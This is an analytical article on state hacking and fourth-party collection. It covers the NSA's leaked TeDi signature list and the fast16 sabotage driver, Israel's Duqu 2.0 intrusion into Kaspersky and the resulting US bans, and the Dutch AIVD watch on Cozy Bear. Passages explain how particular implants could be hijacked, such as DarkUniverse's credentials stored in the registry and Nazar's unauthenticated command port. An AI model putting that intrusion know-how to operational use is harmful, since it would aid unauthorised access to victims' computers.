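The Intercept's sources traced TeDi to 2007, when hackers, probably Chinese, stole designs for the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter and other sensitive data from American defence contractors. The NSA set up the team to notice such thefts as they happened. One source suggested that without such a team, the government might have learned of a theft only five years later. At first the team concentrated on Chinese and Russian groups.

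The signatures' purpose later changed to helping the NSA's hackers decide whether to stay on a machine. They had begun to worry that other hackers on it could steal their tools, watch them work, or attract investigators through carelessness. According to The Intercept, the agency also wanted to see what the other hackers were stealing and how.

All of this comes from anonymous officials, but the files support part of it. Remarks such as "please pull back" make sense only for an operator on somebody else's computer, so there is little doubt about the later purpose. The defensive origin rests mainly on the officials' word, though it fits the first signature on the list, which Bencsáth's team matched to malware found on the US military's network.

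The same release contained notes in which NSA operators recorded their intrusions. Check Point Research's *Nazar* (2020) quotes notes from the morning of 7 November 2012, when an operator wrote "checking logs - we are clean" and, four minutes later, "conficker still on target". Conficker was a worm that had infected computers all over the world, so finding it did not imply that a foreign service was involved. The notes do not mention TeDi, but they show that operators kept track of other people's malware and sometimes continued working on machines where it was present.

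### Why several services end up on one machine

The best-known case of crowding is the "Magnet of Threats", a computer at a research institute in the Middle East. Kaspersky's researchers examined it in March 2014, and the investigation exposed the Equation Group. Besides that group's malware, they found Regin, which The Intercept describes as British, and parts of Flame, a spying kit that researchers believe to be Israeli. They also found malware from Animal Farm, a group linked to French intelligence, and from the Spanish-speaking group Careto and the Russian-speaking group Turla.

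Several groups can end up on the same computer because services with similar interests want the same institutes and ministries, and the same few computers within an institute. An intelligence official told The Intercept that where the NSA knew a region poorly, the presence of several other groups was a good sign that it was "on the right box". A scan for rivals could therefore also guide the choice of targets, a mild form of the "tasking-by-proxy" that Guerrero-Saade and Raiu describe.

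Normally, nothing stops intruders from accumulating on the same computer. Guerrero-Saade compares the problem with air traffic, where a failure to coordinate ends in a collision that everybody can see. A computer can run several implants for years without any visible sign, because it is built to run many programs at once. Allies can agree not to interfere with each other's operations, but no service tells even its closest partners about all its targets.

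These implants can coexist unnoticed until someone investigates the computer. Kaspersky's researchers took one Equation Group driver from the Magnet of Threats and used it to find more than ten years of the group's operations elsewhere. The NSA lost much of its secrecy because one of its implants was on a computer that other groups had also infected. The instructions to pull back were meant to prevent this kind of exposure.

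Researchers have matched Flame, Turla and Animal Farm, among other groups, to the NSA's signatures, so it is unclear why the NSA's implant was on the institute's computer. The NSA may have installed it before the other groups arrived, in which case a scan on the day of entry would have missed them, or before the team had written the signatures. The operators may also have decided that the institute was worth the risk. The Intercept reported that they could choose to proceed with extra caution, and a computer that attracted five other groups was presumably valuable.

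### Matching the numbers to known groups

Bencsáth's team had the file names and registry entries but not the malware they came from. They searched for each trace on Google and in the lab's own collection of about 150 terabytes of malicious files. When a trace matched known malware, they checked which group researchers had already blamed for it. They found thousands of samples but, by their own account, definitively identified only a handful of groups and made plausible guesses about many more.

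They concluded that SIG1 is Agent.btz, a worm that got into the US military's classified network after a soldier picked up an infected USB stick at an internet café in Afghanistan. Researchers attribute it to Russia. They also concluded that SIG8 is Stuxnet, which the United States helped make, according to most accounts. A former official supported this match, telling The Intercept that the team added signatures for Stuxnet in 2010, after it had begun to spread out of control. "There were cleanup efforts," he said.

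The team matched SIG16 to Flame. Separately, an official told The Intercept that SIG16 was an Israeli group, which matches what researchers believe about Flame. SIG25 is Dark Hotel, a group that spied on executives, government agencies and organisations in North Korea, Japan and India. Kaspersky's researchers found signs that it came from South Korea. That would make it the second South Korean operation the NSA is known to have watched, after the one in the staff discussion thread.

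According to SecurityWeek, the team also linked signatures to the Russian group APT28, the French group Animal Farm and several Chinese groups, including the one that broke into Google in 2009. NSA staff were looking for implants from Israel, France and South Korea even though all three countries cooperate with the agency.

The Intercept counted at least 45 state operations in the files, but the number of groups must be smaller, since Infosecurity Magazine lists two signatures for Flame, SIG9 and SIG16, and another, SIG10, for its likely predecessor Miniflame. Most of the 45 were hard to identify. One of the traces in SIG32 leads to malware that the antivirus company Trend Micro first detected in 2010. Nobody had connected that malware with a state, and Bencsáth thought SIG32 might be a group unknown to the public.

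Outsiders have difficulty identifying the groups partly because the signatures are so short. Security companies often collect dozens or hundreds of traces of a group, but the NSA typically used between two and five, and sometimes only one. Bencsáth's team suspected that the agency was limiting the damage if someone stole the files, which later happened. One of the officials who spoke to The Intercept gave a simpler reason, that two or three telltale signs are enough. They probably were enough for an NSA operator, who only needed to know that somebody else was there.

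### Can the order of the list date the NSA's knowledge?

One of The Intercept's sources said that the NSA team numbered the signatures in the order it wrote them. If so, a signature's number roughly shows when the agency learned of the group. Bencsáth's team used this to argue that the NSA was tracking some of Dark Hotel's tools in 2011, before Kaspersky exposed the group in 2014.

Few signatures on the list have known dates to check this against. The Intercept dated SIG1 to 2007 and the Stuxnet signatures to 2010. The Shadow Brokers' files are thought to have left the NSA in 2013, which gives the latest possible date for SIG45. The team would therefore have written 37 signatures between SIG8 and the theft, or about one a month over three years. SIG25 is the seventeenth of these, and at an even pace it would date from towards the end of 2011, close to the Hungarian estimate.

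But the team probably didn't write signatures at an even pace. By the same reckoning, it wrote only seven in its first three years, so it must have sped up at some point, and SIG25 could date from any time between 2010 and 2013. The first fixed date is also uncertain. William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that the breach with the infected USB stick had happened in 2008, a year later than the date given for the signature, though the worm may have been older. The two Flame signatures, seven places apart, are another reason for caution, because a number reflects when somebody wrote an entry, and the team may have encountered the same group more than once.

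These doubts weaken the three-year figure more than the claim that the NSA was ahead of the public. Even if the team added SIG25 just before the theft, it did so about a year before Kaspersky's report. But a signature needs only a file name, so the NSA may have written some of its 45 without realising that the malware was part of a state's campaign. Trend Micro's entry for the SIG32 malware shows that a company could have a sample on record for years without recognising the campaign behind it.

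Bencsáth said the early date raised the question of whether the NSA should have warned the public about some of these groups. Dark Hotel's victims included the American defence industry. A public warning would have helped them, but it would also have prompted the group to change its tools, and the NSA would have lost a way of recognising the group on other computers.

### DarkUniverse and Nazar

Researchers kept using the list for leads. In 2019 Kaspersky's *DarkUniverse* identified SIG27 as a spying kit used from 2009 to 2017. Its operators sent each victim an individually written email with a malicious Office document, and built a new copy of the malware each time. Kaspersky found about 20 victims, civilian and military, in nine countries including Syria, Iran, Ethiopia and Russia, and assumed there were many more.

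Kaspersky connected DarkUniverse, with medium confidence, to a group called ItaDuke because of shared code. CyberScoop's *Shadow Brokers data dump tipped researchers off to a mysterious APT* describes ItaDuke as having targeted Chinese minorities. Many of DarkUniverse's commands are Spanish words, such as "pantalla" for taking a screenshot. That might point to the developers' language, but words are easy to plant, and Kaspersky did not name a country.

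SIG37 consists of one file name, godown.dll. The Hungarian team tentatively attributed it to Iron Tiger, a group thought to be Chinese, based on an automated comment on a file uploaded to VirusTotal, a website for checking suspicious files. Guerrero-Saade corrected this mistake in *Nazar* (2020), published on his research blog, Epic Turla. He showed that the file was a copy of a computer's memory made while a McAfee antivirus installer was running. It was full of unrelated malware names because antivirus programs carry lists of them.

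Guerrero-Saade found the real godown.dll in a kit that he called Nazar, after a folder name that seemed to derive from Persian. The kit dates mostly from 2010 to 2013, and its known victims were all in Iran. He suggested that the NSA had come across it there because the agency had implants on the same computers. If the kit was Iranian, it might have been a tool for domestic surveillance, but he had little confidence in that idea.

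Check Point Research, which analyzed Nazar soon afterwards, was unimpressed by its quality. Most of it consists of code that was freely available at the time, and the file that led to its discovery only shuts down the computer. The NSA's list therefore included less skilled hackers as well as the world's best. Check Point also noticed that the antivirus data in the misleading file included the names of several Nazar components. Some security company could therefore detect Nazar by 2015, two years before the leak, but had not publicly described it.

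Researchers took years to identify the groups behind the signatures, but a hacking group could search the list for its own file names in a few minutes. Any group that found them learned that the NSA had known about it since 2013 or earlier. DarkUniverse went quiet in 2017. Kaspersky thought the leak might have been the reason, although the group may have moved on to newer tools. The leak also exposed the NSA's own tools. The agency had drawn up the driver list to keep rivals away from them, and the list begins with the file names of its implants, each next to its codename. Guerrero-Saade reckons that this one text file would have been enough to expose a large part of the Equation Group's tools.

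### fast16

An operator who found a driver called fast16 would have seen the remark "Nothing to see here – carry on", which is unlike the others in the driver list. There was no public explanation of what fast16 was until April 2026, when SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) described it as a sabotage tool at least five years older than Stuxnet.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, came across the fast16 driver indirectly. Its researchers were looking for the earliest advanced Windows malware with a built-in interpreter for Lua, a small programming language that several state-built spying kits have used. They found a program called svcmgmt.exe, which had been on VirusTotal for nearly a decade and which almost no antivirus product flagged. A line of text left in the program by its developers' tools gave the location of a file named fast16.pdb in a folder for drivers.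 This led the researchers to the driver, fast16.sys, which svcmgmt.exe also carried in encrypted form.

The driver is date-stamped 19 July 2005, and the program that carries it 30 August 2005. Developers can forge these stamps, but the 2005 dates are consistent with the driver's inability to run on Windows 7 or later.

fast16 steals nothing. Once installed, it watches for certain programs as Windows reads them from the disk and changes their instructions in memory, so that the programs give slightly wrong results. SentinelLABS turned its 101 rules for recognising targets into search patterns and ran them against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and these were tools for precise calculation. The best matches were LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions, the structural engineering package PKPM, and MOHID,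 which models the movement of water. The carrier program also spread to other computers on the same network, so that somebody who repeated a calculation on the next machine was likely to get the same wrong answer. Any service that was quietly copying a victim's results would have collected the same false figures.

SentinelLABS did not name the state responsible. The NSA's remark is the main reason to suspect the United States or a close ally, because an agency that told its operators to retreat from unfamiliar CD-burning software would be unlikely to let them ignore an unknown sabotage tool. The tool's possible targets also fit, since they include LS-DYNA, which public reports have mentioned in connection with Iranian research relevant to nuclear weapons. The files also contain version markers in a style from the Unix systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which SentinelLABS took as a sign of long-serving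 engineers from a government or military background. However, many countries have such engineers, and PKPM is a Chinese product, which would suggest a target in China as much as one in Iran.

The remark does not settle who built fast16. On the same list, friendly tools came with an instruction to seek help and the NSA's own implants had codenames beside them, but fast16 had neither. One explanation is that the operation was so secret that the NSA did not want its operators even to ask about it, much as it kept them ignorant of Stuxnet. But the agency might also have analysed another country's tool and found it harmless to its own work. fast16 has only a minimal reporting channel, which passes along the names of network connections, so it was unlikely to catch an NSA operator at work or steal any tools. The first explanation seems more likely, because the second requires the NSA to have known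 of a foreign sabotage campaign and joked about it. SentinelLABS looked for a common source behind the Lua-based kits, which include Flame and one of Animal Farm's tools, but found no direct connection that might have settled the question.

### From detecting rivals to stealing from them

TeDi is strong evidence that the NSA searched for other states' hackers on the computers it entered and often withdrew when it found them. It is much weaker evidence of fourth-party collection, because none of the published remarks is an instruction to copy a rival's files or take over its implant. Guerrero-Saade in effect equates the wish to avoid hostile services on a machine with the fear of fourth-party collection. On that reading, the files mostly show the NSA protecting itself from such collection.

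The instruction to seek help could still have led to a good deal of theft. The operator reported the find to somebody who knew more, and the files don't record what that person did with it. The NSA's hacking unit had a fourth-party team by 2011, when the signature list was still growing, and at least some of these finds probably reached it. The NSA may also have collected some of the traces in the signatures by spying. Agent.btz was on the American military's own network, but Nazar's victims were in Iran, so the NSA most likely learned of it while spying there. Other file names could have come from a rival's own server.

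Some of the groups on the list would have been easy to steal from. DarkUniverse's operators opened a separate cloud storage account for each victim, which the malware used to upload stolen files and receive commands. The account's user name and password were stored in the victim's Windows registry, so anyone else who controlled that computer could have read them, logged in and taken whatever files were there.

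Nazar was even more exposed. It had no fixed command server and waited for messages to arrive at a particular network port. The code that Check Point Research published checks only that a message came to that port in the right format, then replies to whoever sent it. Check Point wrote a short script that could act as the attacker. An NSA operator with a copy of Nazar could have worked out the same commands and used them to fetch files, log keystrokes or switch on the microphone on any infected computer that such messages could reach. That would have been the simplest form of victim stealing, but no leaked document or tool shows that the NSA ever tried it.

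## The Israeli intrusion into Kaspersky and the NSA tools

Russian spies used Kaspersky's antivirus software to steal NSA hacking tools in 2014 or 2015, according to anonymous officials who spoke to three American newspapers in October 2017. The officials said that Israeli spies, who had broken into Kaspersky's network, watched the Russians at work and warned the NSA. Readers can compare parts of this account with Kaspersky's published investigations and with the court case against an NSA employee who took classified material home.

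### What the newspapers reported

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 5 October with *Russian Hackers Stole NSA Data on U.S. Cyber Defense* (Lubold and Harris, 2017). It reported that an NSA contractor had put highly classified material on his home computer, which ran Kaspersky's software. Hackers working for the Russian government apparently learned of the files through the software and then stole them. The files described how the NSA broke into foreign networks and defended American ones, and included some of its code. Investigators did not know how the software had recognised the material, or whether anyone at Kaspersky had told the Russian government. *Kaspersky and the Third Major Breach of NSA's Hacking Tools* (emptywheel, 2017), a post on the journalist Marcy Wheeler's blog, pointed out that the Journal mentioned this uncertainty far down in its article.

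Five days later the New York Times reported how the Americans had found out. According to its story, which also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets*, Israeli officers hacked Kaspersky in 2014. From inside the company's network, they watched in real time as Russian government hackers searched computers worldwide for the code names of American intelligence programmes. The hackers searched with Kaspersky's software, which 400 million people used. The Israelis gave the NSA screenshots and other documentation.

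*Israel tipped off the NSA* (2017), a Washington Post story carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the Israelis saw the tools on Kaspersky's network in 2015 and notified the NSA, which investigated and concluded that the Russian government had them. The NSA traced the loss to an employee of TAO, its hacking unit. The New York Times's sources instead described a search in progress. Both accounts could be true, but the files alone would not implicate Russia, since an antivirus company collects malware as part of its work.

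The Journal's second story, on 11 October, made the strongest allegations. *Russia has turned Kaspersky software into espionage tool*, a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, reports that the software had searched for terms as broad as "top secret". Officials told the Journal that nobody could have changed the software to do this without the company's knowledge.

The accounts also conflict on smaller points. The Journal called the man a contractor and the Post an employee. The Intercept's *How Russian Firm Might Have Siphoned Tools From the NSA* (2017) noted that the Journal dated the NSA's discovery of the source to spring 2016, while the Times dated the discovery of the theft to 2015. The Times added that the NSA had learned of the software's role only "recently", which is hard to reconcile with an Israeli warning about the software in 2014 or 2015. The officials who spoke to the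 newspapers also had a motive, because the leaks helped to justify the US government's order, three weeks before the first story, that its agencies remove Kaspersky's products.

The evidence for each link in the chain is of a different kind:

| Link | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| An NSA developer took classified material home | Court record |
| Kaspersky's software found NSA malware on a home computer and uploaded it | Kaspersky's own report; anonymous officials |
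| The computer belonged to that developer | Press reports and matching details |
| Hackers broke into Kaspersky's network in 2014 | Kaspersky's own report |
| The hackers were Israeli | Anonymous officials; hints from Kaspersky's founder |
| Russian services used the software to search for American secrets | Anonymous officials; Kaspersky denies any knowledge or involvement |
| Russian services obtained the NSA's files | Anonymous officials |
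| Israel warned the NSA | Anonymous officials |

### Duqu 2.0

Kaspersky had announced the break-in more than two years before the newspapers connected it with the NSA. In *Duqu is back*, a statement of 10 June 2015, the company said it had detected the intrusion that spring while testing a prototype product designed to catch advanced attackers. It named the malware Duqu 2.0, after a spying kit from 2011 that researchers had linked to Stuxnet.

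According to Kaspersky's *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015), the intruders first targeted an employee in a small Asia-Pacific office, probably with a deceptive email. Kaspersky could not be sure because the intruders had wiped the mailbox and browsing history on one of the first computers they infected. They then appear to have exploited a Windows flaw that turns an ordinary user into an administrator of the whole network, which let them install software on other computers much as a company's own technicians do. Many machines received a small backdoor, and those of more interest received an 18-megabyte spying kit with dozens of plug-ins. The malware ran in memory and left almost nothing on the disk. One component tampered with Kaspersky's own antivirus program so that it treated the intruders' software as trusted.

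Microsoft fixed the flaw in November 2014, so the intruders probably got in before then. Other components have apparently genuine date stamps from July and August of that year.

Kaspersky did not name a country, but it published strong hints. The group behind the 2011 malware worked less on Fridays, not at all on Saturdays, and started its week on Sunday. Kaspersky concluded that the same people, or close partners, made Duqu 2.0, because its makers must have had the unpublished source code of the original. The group had also attacked venues of the talks on Iran's nuclear programme. The code contained false clues, including the nickname of a Chinese military hacker, but Kaspersky thought them easy to spot. According to *Israel Exposed Russian Hack into U.S. Intelligence, the New York Times Reports* (Kahan, 2017), the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist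 that the hackers wrote from right to left and had "offices North of Tel-Aviv".

The intruders were after Kaspersky's new technology and its investigations of other states' hackers, particularly the Equation Group (the NSA) and Regin (GCHQ). They were also interested in the Kaspersky Security Network, the cloud system through which customers' computers report suspicious files. A spy with access to that system could well have seen NSA malware arriving from a customer, so the Post's account of what the Israelis found is plausible. Neither of the 2015 documents contains anything about Russian hackers using the network. Kaspersky later said it had found no intrusion other than Duqu 2.0, but it had overlooked the Israelis for months, so this is only weak evidence that there were no others.

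### The archive from Maryland

After the newspaper stories, Kaspersky searched its old records for the incident and published the results in November 2017 as *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*.

The investigation centered on "silent signatures". An ordinary antivirus signature alerts the customer when it matches a file. A silent one sends the file to the company without an alert, so that analysts can test a new signature or find more parts of a hacking kit. Other antivirus companies use them too, and customers agree to this in the terms of service. In 2014 Kaspersky was using silent signatures to hunt for the Equation Group's malware, which it had first found that March on the Magnet of Threats.

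The investigators went through every alert from these signatures since June 2014. Most came from real victims of the Equation Group or were false alarms, but one computer had set off many in a short time. Its internet address was in a range that the provider Verizon used around Baltimore. Between 11 September and 17 November 2014, the software found 37 different files associated with the Equation Group on this computer. The folder names indicated that a developer of the malware had plugged in removable drives. Kaspersky's *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident* adds that some files seemed to be new debug versions, which programmers use for testing. This fits the Post's report that the NSA worker was building replacements for tools exposed after Snowden's leaks.

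One of the files was a compressed archive. When Kaspersky's software finds malware in an archive, it uploads the whole archive, so the company also received what appeared to be the malware's source code and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst who opened the archive told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the archive deleted. By the company's account, it kept only the malware programs and later required all analysts to delete any classified material they collected by accident.

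The investigators also found that someone else probably had access to the computer. On 4 October 2014 its user installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that contained a backdoor called Mokes, or Smoke Loader. He must have switched off the antivirus program first, because it would have blocked the installation. Kaspersky listed 121 other kinds of alert on the machine over two months, none related to the Equation Group.

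Much of this account is credible because it is awkward for Kaspersky. The company admitted that it had held the NSA's source code and classified papers, which none of its critics could have proved from public evidence. It also published exact times and the malware's identifying details, which American investigators who knew the computer could have contradicted. It gave the work to analysts of non-Russian origin outside Russia to limit suspicion of Russian influence, and it offered its data for an independent audit. The account is weakest on the deletion, because the report gives no date for it and outsiders cannot confirm that nobody copied the archive beforehand.

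Kaspersky also denied that it had ever written a signature to find classification markings. Its search for such signatures found one from 2015 that included the word "secret" and its Georgian equivalent. An analyst had written it to catch TeamSpy, malware that itself looked for files with such names, and the signature also required a particular folder path that TeamSpy used. Kaspersky suggested that a spy who saw the analyst typing these words might have misinterpreted them. This is a reasonable explanation for a search for "secret", but it does not explain the American code names that the Times reported.

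The company answered those differently, saying that malware often contains its makers' code names. Equation Group files were full of words such as STRAITACID and DRINKPARSLEY, which analysts routinely search for because ordinary programs don't contain them. Matt Tait, a former GCHQ specialist, told The Intercept that a company hunting malware would naturally look for American samples as well as Russian and Iranian ones. He thought that searching for classification markings in documents without malicious code would be indefensible, because it would be spying.

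Much therefore depends on what the software was searching for. The officials' best evidence on this appeared in the Journal's second story, in a passage that a reader posted in the comments on *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools* (Schneier, 2017). US agencies had run controlled experiments on a computer they were monitoring, to see whether Kaspersky's software would react as if it had found classified material. The results persuaded officials that somebody was using the software to look for such material, but they did not describe the test files. If these contained NSA code names or pieces of known malware, an antivirus program would have reacted to them even if nobody was using it to spy.

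### The case against Nghia Hoang Pho

In December 2017, weeks after Kaspersky's report, Nghia Hoang Pho, a 67-year-old TAO developer from Ellicott City, Maryland, pleaded guilty to keeping classified material at home. He had worked for TAO since 2006 and admitted taking home top secret documents, on paper and in digital form, from 2010 to March 2015, according to the US Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Willful Retention of National Defense Information*. In September 2018 a judge sentenced him to 66 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison*.

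Prosecutors had asked for eight years. Wheeler's *The Two Legitimacy Problems with the Nghia Pho Sentence* (emptywheel, 2018) quotes Pho's explanation that he needed the material to write better performance reviews and get a promotion before he retired. The prosecutors replied that nobody takes secrets home for five years to prepare an annual review, and that some of the material had nothing to do with his work. Pho denied sending anything to anyone. The prosecutors did not accuse him of passing secrets to a foreign state, and one of the Post's sources had earlier said there "wasn't any malice" in the unnamed employee's case.

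Neither the Justice Department's announcements nor the NSA's letter to the court mentions Kaspersky or Russia, though part of the plea agreement is sealed. In the letter, the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, told the judge that Pho had left a large volume of sophisticated collection tools on devices connected to the internet, which gave the agency "no choice but to abandon certain important initiatives" (NSA, 2018). Rogers explained that once the government loses control of classified material, it must often treat the material as compromised. The letter therefore doesn't show whether the NSA knew of a theft or only feared one.

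News outlets nevertheless identified Pho as the man in the story, including in SecurityWeek's *Ex-NSA Hacker Sentenced to Jail Over Kaspersky Leak* and Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018). They are very probably right. Pho had the same job in the same unit as the Post's unnamed employee, lived in the area that Kaspersky's report had identified before the government named him, and was taking material home during the weeks of the alerts. His case confirms that the NSA's tools were on a vulnerable home computer, but not that Russian spies took them.

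### How Russia could have got the files

According to the Post, nobody had publicly established how the Russians obtained the tools. Journalists, former intelligence officers and Kaspersky have proposed several routes, some of which fit what the Israelis reportedly saw better than others.

The officials behind the Journal's second story thought Kaspersky had cooperated. One former official called the company a "witting partner". Dave Aitel, a former NSA analyst, told The Intercept that somebody inside Kaspersky, either an agent of the FSB (Russia's security service) or an employee, had been told to search for the code names. Steven Hall, who ran the CIA's Russia operations, argued that Eugene Kaspersky was at the mercy of President Putin and could hardly refuse a request. Some American officials were also suspicious because of two events in 2015. CyberScoop, as quoted in emptywheel's *On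 the Kaspersky Hack* (2017), reported that Kaspersky's sales staff had boasted to US agencies that its software could help capture terrorism suspects. In July, after the FBI had begun examining the company, the FSB summoned CIA officers in Moscow and told them not to interfere with it.

The FSB's protest has an innocent explanation. Wheeler pointed out that the FSB also investigates computer crime, so Kaspersky would have reported the Duqu 2.0 break-in to it. The company had said in June that it was asking police in several countries to investigate. Tait also saw a commercial objection to the theory that Kaspersky cooperated. Rival companies regularly take apart Kaspersky's signatures, and a signature designed to find American secrets would have ruined the business when somebody noticed it. Aitel answered that Kaspersky could have sent such signatures to only a few customers.

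An insider could have stolen the archive without the involvement of the company's leadership. Kaspersky said that a second group of staff reviews every signature, which would make it difficult for one employee to add an improper search. But a Russian agent could have copied the archive after Kaspersky's software had uploaded it for legitimate reasons, without writing a signature. In that case, most of the company's denials would be true, but not its finding that it had no sign of the data leaving its network. Nobody has publicly identified such an insider.

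Another possibility is that Russian intelligence intercepted the archive without help from anyone inside Kaspersky. The company's customer data travelled through Russian internet providers, where the state's surveillance system, SORM, can copy traffic. The FBI warned American companies about this. Kaspersky replied that the data was encrypted and that it did not decrypt it for the government. Andrei Soldatov, an expert on Russian surveillance, doubted that encryption offered much protection, because a Russian company needs a licence from the FSB to handle encrypted information, which in his view makes the company "completely transparent" to the service. If the FSB did have the keys, it could have read the archive in transit.

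But a tap on an internet provider cannot make antivirus software search for anything. The Intercept therefore suggested that Kaspersky's analysts might have found NSA code names in malware and written silent signatures for them, and that Russian spies then copied the files these signatures collected through such a tap. In that case the Israelis would have seen Kaspersky's ordinary work but not the Russians, since a tap at a provider leaves no trace in the company's network.

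Russian hackers could also have broken into Kaspersky's servers, where the files might have been unencrypted. The Israelis had shown that this was possible, and if both services were on the network, the Israelis could have watched the Russians directly. Wheeler suggested that one service might have followed the other in, or that the FSB might have taken the files while investigating the Israeli break-in. The latter would be simple, but it would have happened after Kaspersky had found the Israelis, too late for the Israelis to see it.

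Kaspersky suggested that the thieves had broken into the home computer directly. The Journal's first story partly fits this, since it reported that Russian hackers targeted the man after learning about his files. The Mokes backdoor was for sale on Russian criminal forums, and in late 2014 its command-and-control servers were registered under a name in Hunan, China, so almost anyone could have bought it. A backdoor in a pirated copy of Office infects whoever downloads it. To reach the NSA's tools this way, a Russian service would have had to notice one valuable victim among the criminals' many, or receive a tip. Kaspersky's software blocked the backdoor from contacting its server whenever the software was running, but the backdoor could have got through while the user had it switched off.

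If the Israelis identified Russian government hackers in Kaspersky's systems, cooperation, an insider or a break-in is likely, and interception or Mokes could at most have helped. The Intercept noted that none of the newspapers explained how the Israelis could tell government hackers from Kaspersky's employees. Screenshots of someone searching for NSA code names would look much the same whether that person worked for Kaspersky or the Russian government.

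In September 2017 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US government, concluded in a classified report that the FSB had "probable access" to Kaspersky's customer databases and source code. Its analysts presumably had the Israeli material. If the screenshots had clearly shown Russian hackers working through Kaspersky's systems, "probable" would be an oddly weak word, even though such reports are usually cautious. The most plausible route seems to be an insider or help compelled by the state, but there is little public evidence for either.

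### A company in the middle

Kaspersky is not an intelligence service, and its customers had agreed to let it collect suspicious files. So if Russian spies copied the NSA's tools from its servers, they were not stealing from another service's operation. In Guerrero-Saade and Raiu's scheme this would be third-party collection, because the files came through a company. The Intercept called it fourth-party collection because the technique is the same as when one service steals from another. Kaspersky's software runs on customers' computers and sends files to central servers, where they are stored for analysts, so its network is exposed at the same points as a hacking operation.

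The Israeli part fits the definition more closely. By the officials' account, Israel broke into Kaspersky and watched a Russian operation, learning what the Russians were looking for and whom they were spying on. Israel did not need access to Russia's own servers because the Russians were working through Kaspersky's network. That would be active collection against a Russian operation, and it led Israel to warn the NSA, much as Dutch spies alerted the United States to Russian hackers they were watching. If the anonymous officials were wrong about the Russian search, Israel only hacked a company and found American malware there, which is not fourth-party collection.

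The NSA had known for years how useful an antivirus company's position could be. In its CAMBERDADA project, it read the emails that customers sent to such companies. The New York Times reported that the agency banned its analysts from using Kaspersky at work, in large part because it had exploited antivirus software for its own hacking. According to a Snowden document from February 2012, NSA hackers were not to put new implants on computers with recent versions of Kaspersky's program, because of its cloud reporting. A former intelligence analyst told The Intercept that the hackers needed a mission director's permission to hack such a machine at all. Yet an employee of the same hacking unit apparently ran the program at home on a computer that held the unit's tools.

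Once the archive had left that computer, the NSA could not know how many parties had a copy. Kaspersky had received it, the Russian government reportedly obtained the tools, and the Israelis had at least seen some of them. None of the newspapers reported whether Israel kept copies. According to the Times, the loss was apparently unrelated to the Shadow Brokers leak.

### The American bans

American officials had turned against Kaspersky before the public learned of Israel's intrusion. At a Senate hearing in May 2017, six heads of intelligence and law enforcement agencies answered "No" when senators asked whether they would be comfortable with its software on their computers, as Riechmann (2017) recalled in *Russian hackers target secrets taken by NSA worker*. On 13 September, the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian federal agencies 90 days to begin removing the company's products.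 The Times reported that the order rested largely on intelligence from Israel's intrusion. The department warned that the Russian government could exploit the software's access "whether acting on its own or in collaboration with Kaspersky", but it did not accuse the company of collusion.

According to Pisani and Nakashima (2017), in *Confusion hits consumer market over US ban of Kaspersky*, Best Buy and Office Depot also soon stopped selling the software, although one security researcher thought that most consumers had no need for alarm. In December 2017 Congress extended the ban to the whole federal government, including the military. Kaspersky sued, arguing among other things that Congress was punishing it without a trial. A federal appeals court rejected the case in November 2018, holding that the law was meant to protect government networks.

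In June 2024 the Commerce Department went further and prohibited Kaspersky from selling its software to anyone in the United States. New sales had to stop on 20 July, and updates for existing customers on 29 September. The department said that Russia could compel the company to hand over customers' data, and that the software could install malicious code or withhold updates. The Treasury imposed sanctions on twelve of the company's senior staff, but not on Eugene Kaspersky. The company replied that the decision was based on the political climate and theoretical concerns, and closed its American business.

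The government based the prohibition on what Russian law and privileged software would allow in future, so its case did not depend on how the files were taken or on proof that Kaspersky had helped Russian spies in 2014. Any Russian antivirus company would find that argument hard to answer, because an independent audit can examine its code and records but cannot free it from the FSB's jurisdiction. Kaspersky's offers of outside scrutiny did not change the outcome, and the prohibition still appears to be in force.

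Washington has since acted against a company that is not formally Russian. In late October 2026, *DHS bans Swiss cyber firm from federal systems* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had banned the products of Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from federal systems. The order followed years of scrutiny of the company's Russian ties under several administrations, according to *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny over Russian ties* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

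## The Dutch watch on the Russian group Cozy Bear

In the summer of 2014, hackers from the AIVD, the Dutch civilian intelligence and security service, broke into a computer network in Moscow used by the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear, also known as APT29. Since 2010 the group had attacked governments, energy companies and telecommunications firms around the world, including Dutch ministries. The operation became public in January 2018, when de Volkskrant published *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, based on a joint investigation with the television programme Nieuwsuur. The journalists relied on six anonymous American and Dutch sources who knew the material. The AIVD declined to comment.

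### The camera in the corridor

The operation began with some luck, when the AIVD's hackers obtained information that contained a clue to where Cozy Bear worked. The newspaper could not describe this information. The hackers were a small team with permission to attack hostile networks, part of a digital unit of 80 to 100 people. After weeks of preparation, they got into the network of a university building next to Red Square, most likely before flight MH17 crashed in Ukraine on 17 July 2014.

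About ten people usually worked in the group's room, though not always the same ten. A security camera in the corridor outside recorded everyone who went in or out. The AIVD took control of that camera too. It kept a picture of every visitor, and analysts at its headquarters in Zoetermeer compared the pictures with those of known Russian spies. From this the AIVD concluded that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, led the group.

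Security companies usually attribute hacking from code, working hours and choice of victims, and a careful group can fake much of that. Visits by known SVR officers are harder to fake. But identifying the visitors depends on the quality of the AIVD's file of faces, and nobody has published any of the pictures. An officer who visits a hacking team might also be its customer rather than its commander.

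Nine months earlier, in April 2017, the Washington Post had reported that a Western intelligence agency had hacked both the Russians' computers and the cameras in their workspace. According to the extract in Atlantic Council's *It Took 'Hand to Hand' Cyber Combat*, former officials said the ally could see the hackers' faces. The Dutch and American accounts agree, but they may not be independent, since some of the Dutch journalists' sources were American and could also have talked to the Post.

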